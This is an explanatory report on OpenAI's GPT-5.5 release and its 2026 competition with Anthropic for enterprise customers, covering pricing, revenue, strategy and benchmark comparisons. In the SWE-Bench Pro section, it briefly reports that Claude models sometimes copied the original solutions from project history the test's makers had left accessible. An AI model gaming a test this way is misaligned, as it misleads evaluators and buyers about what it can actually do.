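# GPT-5.5 and the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers in 2026

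## How do AI companies sell to businesses?

OpenAI and Anthropic are San Francisco companies that develop large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write prose and software, and operate other programs. Both sell to private users and to enterprise customers, meaning businesses and public bodies that pay for AI, though some sources use the term only for large organisations. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, only weeks after GPT-5.4, and promoted it for coding and office work in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). In a *Fortune* article that day, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, Goldman (2026) took the short interval as a sign of how fiercely the leading AI companies were competing for enterprise customers.

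### The two companies and their products

OpenAI was founded in 2015 and is best known for its chatbot, ChatGPT. According to company figures reported by Goldman, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, over 50 million subscribers and 9 million paying business users in April 2026. ChatGPT Business gives teams a shared workspace, and customers can buy it online without a salesperson. ChatGPT Enterprise is for larger organisations. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, files or a command line, and a coding agent uses them to write, test and change software. OpenAI also sells access to its models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send text to a model and get text back.

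Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Its models and chatbot are both called Claude. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that enterprise clients provide more than 80% of its revenue.

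Anthropic's range in spring 2026 looked much like OpenAI's. It had a Team plan for smaller groups, an Enterprise plan, an API and a coding agent, Claude Code, which first appeared as a research preview in February 2025. It also had Claude Cowork, an agent for office work released as a preview in January 2026. According to the prospectus quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), Cowork reads files, moves through applications and carries out multi-step jobs by itself, without showing the user the underlying code. A business can also buy Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, in which case the cloud provider sends the bill.

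### Seats and tokens

One of the two basic ways AI companies charge businesses is by the seat, a subscription for one employee at a fixed monthly price. In April 2026 OpenAI cut the price of a ChatGPT Business seat from $25 to $20 a month for customers who pay by the year, according to its *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). At the new price, a firm with 40 seats paid 40 × $20 × 12 = $9,600 a year, regardless of how much its employees used them.

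The other way is to charge by the token, the unit of text that models process, which is about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI set GPT-5.5's API price at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If an insurer's software sends the model a 1,500-word claim letter (2,000 tokens) and gets back a 375-word summary (500 tokens), the insurer pays 1 cent for the input and 1.5 cents for the output. Ten thousand such letters a month cost $250.

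The text a model writes (output) costs more than the text it reads (input) because writing takes more runs of the model. As Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains, a model can process a whole incoming text in one run but produces its answer one token at a time, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs. Anthropic charges roughly five times as much for output as for input, and OpenAI charged six times as much for GPT-5.5.

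Most business plans combine the two methods. The table uses the prices OpenAI announced in April 2026 and those in Anthropic's *Updates to Claude Team* (January 2026). The Enterprise terms come from Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, which describes the contracts for new customers.

| Plan | Fixed price per seat per month | Charge for use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business, standard seat | $20, paid yearly | None, up to a limit |
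| ChatGPT Business or Enterprise, Codex-only seat | None | Every token |
| Claude Team, standard seat | $20 paid yearly, $25 paid monthly | None, up to a limit |
| Claude Team, premium seat | $100 paid yearly, $125 paid monthly | None, up to five times the standard limit |
| Claude Enterprise | A seat fee | Every token, at API prices |
| Either company's API | None | Every token |

The Claude Enterprise fee covers access to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork but includes no usage, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Some older contracts did include a usage allowance, but Anthropic moves those customers to the new terms when they renew. ChatGPT Enterprise customers who want more usage than their seats include can either buy credits or sign a contract that charges for tokens in dollars, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. OpenAI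 stopped offering Codex-only seats to new ChatGPT Business customers on 24 June 2026.

When a supplier charges per seat, it bears the risk of heavy use by employees, which is why seats come with limits. Charging per token shifts that risk to the customer. Much of Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* covers spending caps for groups and individuals, and the guide warns administrators that giving everyone Claude Code and Cowork on the first day is the fastest way to run up an unexpected bill.

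### Why an agent brings in more than a chat

That warning has to do with how agents work. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code sessions gives the example of a programmer who asks the agent to fix a failing test. The first request to the model contains the agent's standing instructions and the programmer's message. The model's reply calls for the test file, so Claude Code adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again. The third request adds the file being tested, the fourth adds the edit, and the fifth adds the result of running the test. This small fix takes five requests, each containing everything that came before it.

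Suppliers reduce this cost with caching. The server keeps the work it has done on the earlier part of the conversation, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for reading that part again. Even so, the cost of rereading adds up. The table below compares a chat with an agent in an invented example, using GPT-5.5's prices and the same discount for rereading. In the chat, a user asks ten questions of 200 tokens each and gets ten answers of 400 tokens each. The agent works for an hour and makes 60 requests. Its conversation starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each request, including 500 that the model writes.

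| | Chat of ten questions | Agent working for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 5,600 | 138,000 |
| Reread input tokens | 23,400 | 4,602,000 |
| Output tokens | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost | $0.16 | $3.89 |

The hour of agent work brings in about 24 times as much as the chat, and rereading accounts for more than half of the agent's bill. Without the discount, that bill would be close to $25.

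Measured ratios are larger still. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software faults from GitHub and found that agentic coding used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round conversation about code. The ratio in dollars must be smaller, since most of the extra tokens are cheap rereads, and the models were older than GPT-5.5. But agentic coding almost certainly costs more than conversation, and what businesses pay is consistent with that. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code across its enterprise customers at $150 to $250 per developer per month, or around $13 for each day the developer uses it. The monthly figure is between seven and thirteen times the price of a $20 seat. Claude Enterprise users who do not write code average less than $75 a month, according to the prospectus figures that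 Rijo reports.

One person can also run several agents at once. Anthropic estimates that a team of Claude Code agents, each with its own copy of the context, can use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session. Unlike a chat, the agents can keep working while the person does something else.

The bill is also hard to predict. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs at the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The models predicted their own token use poorly and nearly always underestimated it. Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions suit a product like ChatGPT because a typical user consumes a limited and predictable amount, but that this assumption doesn't hold for agents. They expect charging by consumption to remain the most practical method until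 forecasts of token use improve.

All this explains much of why coding became the largest business use of AI by spending, but heavy consumption isn't enough unless customers find the result worth paying for. Programming suited the early agents unusually well because the material is already text in files and an agent can run tests to check whether its changes worked, as in the repair above, instead of relying on a person to check each step. Coding added greatly to Anthropic's revenue, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* names Claude Code as the biggest cause of the company's growth.

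### Run-rate revenue

Usage-based revenue, the part that rises and falls with the tokens customers consume, can change a great deal within a few months. A figure for last year then gives little idea of the present size of the business. AI companies and the reporters who cover them therefore tend to quote run-rate revenue, which takes a recent month or quarter and multiplies it up to a full year:

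$100 million of revenue in April × 12 = a run-rate of $1.2 billion.

The company in this example will earn $1.2 billion over the next twelve months only if its average month is as good as April, and it has not yet earned that much in any year. That assumption is fairly safe for subscriptions that customers have already signed for, but less safe for tokens, because a customer can halve its use next month without cancelling anything.

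Companies also have some freedom in how they calculate their revenue run rate. Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter on Anthropic's method. Anthropic reportedly multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by consumption by 13, then adds twelve times its monthly subscription income. The method is legitimate, since thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, but a company that started from a calendar month or a quarter could get a somewhat different figure from the same sales. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) compares Anthropic with OpenAI but cautions that they may not measure revenue the same way.

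### Adoption share and spend share

Outsiders can also try to measure the competition from the customers' side, using two percentages. Adoption share is the percentage of businesses in a sample that pay a supplier anything. Spend share is the percentage of the sample's AI spending that goes to that supplier.

In a hypothetical market, ten firms buy from two suppliers, A and B. Eight firms buy from A and three from B, with one firm buying from both. Each of A's customers buys five seats at $20 a month, for a total of $100 a month per firm. Two of B's customers buy the same number of seats at the same price, and the third pays $4,000 a month for 20 developers to use B's coding agent at $200 each.

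| | Firms that pay | Adoption share | Monthly revenue | Spend share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 8 of 10 | 80% | $800 | 16% |
| Supplier B | 3 of 10 | 30% | $4,200 | 84% |

A leads easily on adoption, and B leads easily on spending. The adoption shares add up to 110% because one firm buys from both. Because firms can do this, one supplier can gain adoption share without the other losing any. One customer accounts for four fifths of all spending. If it switched suppliers, the spending shares would reverse, but the adoption shares would barely change.

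Real spending is at least as lopsided as in the invented market. Ramp (2026), which handles card and bill payments for more than 85,000 American businesses, publishes an index of what they pay for AI. In September 2026, the median firm among those paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, less than a ChatGPT Business seat for each employee would cost. The median among the top 1% was $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. Ramp's earlier analysis, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, found that these heavy spenders use several AI suppliers, so the overlap in the invented market is also realistic.

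Neither measure shows how much good the product does. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that a company may pay for subscriptions its staff rarely open, or may use free tools that leave no payment to observe. The results also depend heavily on the sample. Ramp found that 55.9% of its businesses paid for AI in September 2026, while a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey for the period to early May found that 19.8% of businesses had used it in the previous two weeks. Ramp bases its spend share figures on a smaller group than its adoption figures, the firms that track their token bills with one of its products. It cautions that this group does not represent all the AI spending it sees, although the results point in a similar direction.

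## How had OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic by April 2026?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about twice Anthropic's run-rate revenue. By early April 2026, Anthropic's reported figure was higher, and most of its revenue came from businesses. OpenAI's sales grew by about a quarter in the first two months of the year, but Anthropic's more than tripled in three months. Google also threatened OpenAI that winter, mainly among consumers, and some press accounts do not distinguish that threat from Anthropic's.

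### Anthropic's growth over the winter

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, on 24 November 2025. Customers could use it in Claude Code, a coding agent that was already doing well. In August, Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, had called Claude Code "Anthropic's ChatGPT". *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an analysis Asplund wrote for Sacra soon after GPT-5.5's launch, estimates that Claude Code's run-rate revenue doubled from $1.25 billion at the end of 2025 to $2.5 billion in February 2026, half of it from enterprise customers. Asplund's estimate for OpenAI's Codex is $1 billion in January.

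Anthropic also expanded its agents beyond programming, launching Claude for Excel in October 2025, Cowork in January 2026 and Claude for PowerPoint in February. It had released products more slowly than OpenAI for most of 2025, and Asplund attributes its later speedup to its use of its own coding tools. Opus 4.5 and the three office products came out within a few months of each other, while Claude Code was already growing, so it is hard to say how much of Anthropic's growth Opus 4.5 caused.

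Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to above $30 billion in early April 2026, according to Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026). The table compares these figures with Asplund's estimates for OpenAI.

| | End of 2025 | Latest figure before the launch | One month's revenue at the latest figure | Average growth per month |
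|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $30 billion (early April) | $2.5 billion | 49% |
| OpenAI | $20 billion | $25 billion (February) | $2.1 billion | 12% |

Latin Post gives OpenAI $24 to $25 billion in April as well, which may be the February figure repeated. The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently, so the ranking is less certain than the difference in growth. Anthropic grew faster than it had expected. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, it reached $30 billion, its target for the end of 2026, eight months early.

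If enterprise clients supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in April, as MediaPost reports, they were paying it at an annual rate of about $24 billion. That is close to what OpenAI was taking in from all its customers, including individual subscribers.

Sales of Claude Code, the coding tool that "went viral" and that Axios credits for Anthropic's rise, explain only part of the company's growth. On Sacra's estimates, they added $1.25 billion to the revenue run-rate by February, while the company as a whole added $21 billion by early April. To account for even half of that increase, Claude Code's sales would have had to grow nearly fivefold in less than two months. Much of the rest presumably came from businesses that used Claude through the API, including the makers of other programming tools.

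Asplund's broader and more convincing explanation is that customers who found agentic coding useful soon bought many more tokens, while much of OpenAI's income came from fixed-price subscriptions. OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic, but Asplund notes that advertising to them had not yet brought in much income.

### The two "code reds"

In Silicon Valley, a "code red" is an internal emergency in which a company puts other work aside to deal with a threat. OpenAI had called several before the winter of 2025 in response to rivals, including the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. This section covers two later episodes, in December 2025 and March 2026.

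Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared the December code red in a memo to staff, in response to competition from Google. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Google's new model, Gemini 3, had impressed both experts and the public. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while visits to the ChatGPT website had fallen for the second month that year. OpenAI also faced rumours that many of its large training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than their predecessors.

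The emergency was to last eight weeks, until late January, while the company focused on ChatGPT and the models behind it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in mid-December as its first response to Google, although Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the model had been in preparation for months. To make room, Altman postponed work on advertising, shopping and, to a lesser extent, agents. Delaying agents looks like a mistake in hindsight, because Anthropic was about to sell them in large quantities.

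Business customers were a concern in December too. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI's API business would collapse if Google's models became clearly better. Their article also cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic already ranked first among enterprise customers. OpenAI disputed that estimate. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said at a conference that month that he woke up every day thinking about enterprise. But according to Fortune (2025), he presented the code red as a way of "forcing company focus" at a company that was "doing a bazillion things". Kahn and colleagues do not mention Opus 4.5, which had been released three weeks before they wrote.

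Simo addressed a meeting of the whole company in the second week of March, going by the dates in Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported her remarks on 16 March. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, she told staff that Anthropic's success should be a "wake-up call" and that "We are very much acting as if it's a code red." She avoided declaring one, and in her next sentence, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*, she doubted that "declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense".

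Reuters repeated the *Journal*'s account in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026) but could not verify it. Peers writes that his own publication, The Information, had also reported Simo's talk, so the substance of the account is fairly reliable.

Later articles simplified these events. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, published on launch day, reports that OpenAI "executives" called Anthropic's rise a "code red", though the remarks quoted from the March meeting are all Simo's. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* says OpenAI had been in a code red since at least December as it watched Anthropic's revenue climb, wrongly linking the December alarm to Anthropic. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) distinguishes the December alarm from the one over Anthropic.

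Simo's talk in March came only about six weeks before GPT-5.5's launch, which is very little time to train, test and release a new base model. OpenAI must have begun work on the model earlier, when the company was at least as concerned about Google as about Anthropic. The talk is more likely to have affected how OpenAI presented and sold GPT-5.5 than how it built it. The Next Web's dates, by contrast, make the model look like the product of a nearly five-month campaign against Anthropic.

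### OpenAI's turn to business customers

Simo complained that OpenAI had let Anthropic catch up by trying to do everything at once. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said. She wanted the company to regain its lead in coding and to "nail productivity", especially for businesses. Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were already deciding which projects to cut back.

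Tech Brew's list of OpenAI's side quests includes a social feed of generated videos, a web browser, shopping tools, a health service, consumer devices designed by Jony Ive, possibly humanoid robots, and an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Current and former employees told the *Journal* that the company's strategy had been hard to follow. According to Quartz's summary of their account, computing power moved unpredictably between teams, and the group behind Sora, one of the company's most prominent products, was in the research division instead of the product division.

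Sora was the most visible product that OpenAI gave up. OpenAI launched the app, a video generator with a feed like TikTok's, in September 2025. It reached first place in Apple's App Store but failed to keep its audience. In December, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let OpenAI's products use Disney characters. OpenAI nevertheless shut Sora down in the second half of April, according to Jordamøn (2026), in *The AI Landscape*.

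Asplund puts the cost of Sora at $15 million a day. At that rate, Sora would cost almost $5.5 billion a year, more than a fifth of OpenAI's run-rate revenue in February. Asplund does not explain how he reached the figure, so it is best treated as rough, but it helps explain why OpenAI closed Sora. Video generation and coding agents run on the same scarce chips, and businesses were willing to pay well for coding agents. Asplund describes OpenAI as moving its chips from video generation to coding.

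Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, left OpenAI in April, as did Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer who had been running its scientific research programme. Neither man's project was among the priorities Simo had set out in March. OpenAI had also dropped its plan to let people shop directly inside ChatGPT, a decision The Information reported shortly before the *Journal*'s story.

OpenAI still pursued some side projects. In mid-March it still intended to release the adult mode, and Altman indicated that the hardware plans would continue. On 2 April, less than a month after her talk about side quests, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying TBPN, a talk show. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that she was going on medical leave. Simo had made the case for the new strategy, and she was stepping back three weeks before the launch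 of GPT-5.5, the model meant to serve it.

Part of the change was in how OpenAI reached customers. It placed its own engineers with consulting firms and corporate partners to help businesses adopt its products. Simo's memo on the reshuffle also discussed a venture, reportedly valued at $10 billion before new investment, to distribute OpenAI's technology. According to Axios, AI companies often make deals with private equity firms in the hope that the businesses those firms own will come to depend on their models and become large customers.

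In pursuing business customers, OpenAI was in one respect returning to where it started. Its first commercial product, in 2020, was an API for developers and businesses, and in 2021 it released an early coding model called Codex. ChatGPT's unexpected success in late 2022 then drew it towards consumers. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, told Tech Brew that enterprise customers offered OpenAI larger and more predictable revenue, and that buyers could see the return more clearly in coding.

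The claim that this revenue is larger is easier to defend than the claim that it is predictable, because a customer who pays by the token can easily cut its use. OpenAI still had good reason to want the money. It had signed enormous contracts for computing power, and Axios, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future contracts unless revenue grew faster.

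### OpenAI's position at the launch

Two weeks before GPT-5.5 launched, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) described Anthropic as "gaining ground". On launch day, Bloomberg described GPT-5.5 as a model meant to "keep pace with rivals like Anthropic". The Next Web quotes and endorses that description but goes much further, calling Anthropic's success with enterprise customers the industry's "open secret" and presenting GPT-5.5 as an attempt to win those customers back.

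Payment data soon gave the stronger version some support. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) shows that in April, for the first time, slightly more American businesses in its sample paid Anthropic than OpenAI.

After Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, OpenAI argued in a note to investors that it had added computing capacity faster and more consistently than Anthropic and could therefore support wider use of its products. This was a serious argument, because a supplier that can't meet demand can lose customers. Asplund reports that demand for Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, exceeded Anthropic's capacity, so performance suffered and customers faced tighter usage limits.

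OpenAI published its ChatGPT user figures along with the model and said Codex had 4 million active users. Goldman suggests that the company hoped to counter a belief spreading on social media that it was losing its hold on consumers and had fallen behind Anthropic with businesses.

ChatGPT's 9 million paying business users bear most directly on business revenue, because somebody is paying for each of them. If every one had a ChatGPT Business seat at the new price of $20 a month, they would bring in

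9 million × $20 × 12 = $2.16 billion a year,

or less than a tenth of OpenAI's run-rate revenue. The true figure could be quite different, since some of these users have ChatGPT Enterprise, which is sold on other terms, and some of their employers buy extra credits. API sales come on top. Still, doubling the price would only bring the total to $4.3 billion, less than a fifth of what businesses were apparently paying Anthropic. A large number of seats is compatible with a modest income from them.

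The Codex figure says more about the direction in which OpenAI was moving. In March, Simo had put Codex at more than 2 million weekly users, roughly four times as many as in January, which implies about half a million at the start of the year. If the 4 million at the launch were also weekly users, as Asplund takes them to be, the number had grown about eightfold in under four months. (Asplund's figure for March is only 1 million, which would make the last stretch steeper still.)

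Codex use is less closely tied to business revenue than paid seats are, because private subscribers can use Codex too and use within a plan's limits brings in no extra money. But the growth happened before customers could buy GPT-5.5, so OpenAI was already recovering among programmers without the new model.

The totals for ChatGPT as a whole are the least useful figures for judging its use by businesses. Only about 50 million of its 900 million weekly users, or one in 18, were paying subscribers. Consumer use may still help business sales indirectly, because people who use ChatGPT at home may ask for it at work. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, expected OpenAI to treat its consumer features increasingly as a "funnel" towards enterprise sales.

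OpenAI's statistics had been similarly incomplete in December, when it responded to Menlo's estimate by saying it had more than 1 million business customers. Its survey at the time showed that use of its models had grown elevenfold in a year among technology companies, eightfold in healthcare and sevenfold in manufacturing. Kahn and colleagues noted that the survey did not include the total number of customers or the value of their accounts.

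A few days after the launch, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its own revenue and user targets earlier in the year. OpenAI had nonetheless said it was on course to take in more revenue than Anthropic over 2026 as a whole, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

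## What could GPT-5.5 do, and how did it compare with Claude?

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 in almost every test OpenAI published, usually by a few points. Compared with Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released earlier the same month, it was better at working from a command line and recalling facts, and somewhat worse at financial research and using several outside tools. It was also far more likely to give a wrong answer when it should have declined. Which model was better at programming depended on the test. Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but was limiting its release, so Opus 4.7 was the best Claude model most businesses could buy.

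### The two versions

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, and in Codex to users on those plans and the Go and Edu plans. GPT-5.5 Pro, intended for harder questions, went only to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers in ChatGPT. API customers got neither version at first, because OpenAI was still working on the safeguards for them. The wait lasted only a day, though The Next Web called it "a meaningful delay" for businesses that build on the API.

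GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are the same model, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. GPT-5.5 writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and Pro does more of this reasoning in parallel. That helped it find obscure facts on the web. Pro scored 90.1% on OpenAI's BrowseComp test, compared with 84.4% for the ordinary version. But Pro did slightly worse than the ordinary version on GDPval, a test of office work. Users could also choose among five levels of reasoning, from none to "xhigh" (extra high).

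GPT-5.5's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, was 400,000 tokens in Codex and a million in the API. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, enough for a large set of contracts or the code of a sizeable program. Earlier models often accepted very long texts but lost track of what was in them. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to reproduce one of eight similar passages hidden in a long text. With texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Opus 4.7 32.2%. Opus 4.7 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 in another test, which involves tracing connections through a network described in a text of about 256,000 tokens.

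### Was it a new base model?

On launch day, The Next Web described GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's "first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5". A base model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A company can release many models in a year by repeating this later training on the same base. *Everything You Need to Know About GPT-5.5* (Kirkovska, 2026) explains that all of OpenAI's models between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 were made this way. AI News' *GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's most capable agentic AI model yet* (2026) also reports that the base was new.

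OpenAI did not make this claim in its launch announcement, and The Next Web gives no source for it. OpenAI did not disclose the model's architecture, size or training data. It said in the announcement that it trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, but it could have used them either to train a new base model or to do extensive further training on an old one.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for a new base. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, found that GPT-5.5 improved most over GPT-5.4 in a test of factual knowledge, and a model acquires most of its factual knowledge in the first stage of training. The report of a new base is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. If it is true, the new base did not dramatically improve everything, since GPT-5.5 gained only 0.9 points on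 SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming, and 1.9 points on GDPval.

### The main benchmarks

Six of the tests in OpenAI's announcement bear most directly on the coding and office work that businesses were buying.

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model works at a command line, the text interface programmers use to control a computer. It might have to build a program from its source code or get a badly configured server running. Automated tests then check the result, and the model either passes or fails.

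SWE-Bench Pro tests models on changes that programmers made to real public software projects. Its makers restore the code to its state before the change, describe the problem to the model and ask for a solution. The model succeeds if its solution passes the tests that came with the original change. An average solution adds 120 lines of code across five files, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

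GDPval is OpenAI's own test of office work in 44 occupations. The model receives a brief and produces the work a professional would deliver, such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet. Expert graders compare it with a human professional's work without knowing which is which. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so a score of 84.9% does not mean that 84.9% of the work was correct.

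OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, for example to edit a spreadsheet or change a setting. A script checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. In FinanceAgent, the model has to use company filings to answer research questions like those a junior financial analyst might get, and graders mark its answers against experts' answers. In MCP Atlas, run by the data company Scale AI, the model has to combine several outside tools to answer a request, and its score depends on whether the final answer contains the required facts.

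| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.7% | 75.1% | 69.4% | 13.3 points |
| GDPval | 84.9% | 83.0% | 80.3% | 4.6 points |
| OSWorld-Verified | 78.7% | 75.0% | 78.0% | 0.7 points |
| MCP Atlas | 75.3% | 70.6% | 79.1% | −3.8 points |
| FinanceAgent v1.1 | 60.0% | 56.0% | 64.4% | −4.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 58.6% | 57.7% | 64.3% | −5.7 points |

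On these figures, the models were about equally good at operating a computer, and GPT-5.5 had a large lead only in command-line work. A business choosing a model for financial research had some reason to prefer Claude. It might have preferred GPT-5.5 for questions about office documents, because GPT-5.5 scored 54.1% on another test, OfficeQA Pro, compared with 43.6% for Opus 4.7. That gap is less certain because Anthropic updated its OfficeQA Pro figures for Opus 4.7 in May.

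### How OpenAI made the comparison

The full results in OpenAI's announcement include 20 rows with scores for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 leads in 12 of them. The announcement opens with a shorter table that has scores for both models in seven rows, and GPT-5.5 leads in all seven. Opus 4.7's higher scores on MCP Atlas, FinanceAgent and SWE-Bench Pro appear only in the longer tables near the end, so anyone who read only the opening table would not have seen a test on which Opus 4.7 did better.

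OpenAI also built several of the tests. GDPval still has some value because other organisations can use its tasks, but nobody outside the company can check the tests it keeps private. One of these, Expert-SWE, consists of programming jobs that would take a person an estimated median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but there is no score for any Claude model.

The models were also tested under different conditions. OpenAI ran its own models at the xhigh reasoning level in a research environment, and acknowledges that the results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. For Opus 4.7, it seems to have used mostly Anthropic's published scores. DataNorth's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7* gives the same 69.4% for Terminal-Bench and 64.4% for financial analysis. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench with the model's "thinking", or intermediate reasoning, turned off, according to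 a footnote in its announcement.

GPT-5.5's largest lead in the table therefore comes from comparing a model at its highest reasoning level with one that was not using extended reasoning. The 13-point gap is likely to overstate the lead, but the lead was probably real, since GPT-5.5 also came first when Artificial Analysis ran a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI misreported the scores. For MCP Atlas, OpenAI used a newer figure from Scale AI, which gave Claude a higher score than the 77.3% DataNorth had reported. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro result for GPT-5.4 while checking its own test setup.

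### The dispute over SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI marked the SWE-Bench Pro result with an asterisk and a warning that Opus 4.7 might have memorised some of the problems. The code and its solutions are public, so a model may have seen a solution during training and be able to repeat it without solving the problem. OpenAI had earlier abandoned a related test, SWE-bench Verified, partly because of such contamination. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* also reports that at least 59.4% of the problems OpenAI audited had faulty checks that rejected working solutions.

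The evidence of memorisation came from Anthropic, which disclosed when it released Opus 4.7 that its own screening had flagged some SWE-bench problems. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 held when it removed those problems, but it did not publish a corrected score that could be compared with GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's warning is also incomplete, because OpenAI never disclosed whether GPT-5.5 showed the same signs, as ddxgz points out in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*.

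Anthropic gave more detail about its method for Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's *SWE-bench*, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each solution came from memory, looking for signs such as comments copied word for word. At Anthropic's reference threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems, depending on the version of the test. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

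A rough calculation shows how much memorisation could matter for Opus 4.7. Suppose a similar filter removed 10% of the problems, and that Opus 4.7 had solved every one of them. Its score on the rest would be

(64.3 − 10) ÷ 90 = 60.3%.

If GPT-5.5 solved the removed problems at its usual rate, its score would stay at 58.6% without them, and Claude's lead would fall from 5.7 points to 1.7. This is close to the worst case for Claude, because a model that had memorised nothing would still solve many of those problems. Memorisation could explain much of the lead, but the published figures do not show that it did.

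SWE-Bench Pro's automatic checks also make mistakes. In May, Datacurve, a startup, examined a sample of results and found that the checks had rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. In one case, a model solved the problem but failed because it hadn't created a particular function that the checks required. Datacurve also found that Claude models had sometimes copied the original solution from the project's history, which the test's makers had left accessible.

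Datacurve then published its own test, DeepSWE, with 113 new tasks from 91 public projects. The solutions are about five times as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the instructions are shorter. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 56% and Opus 4.7 54%. Claude models more often missed part of the instructions. For example, when asked to change two parallel parts of a program, they might change only one.

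The 16-point lead is large, but VentureBeat cautions that Datacurve has commercial interests, that the tasks include no C++ or Java, and that every model had to edit files through general commands instead of the tools its developer had trained it to use.

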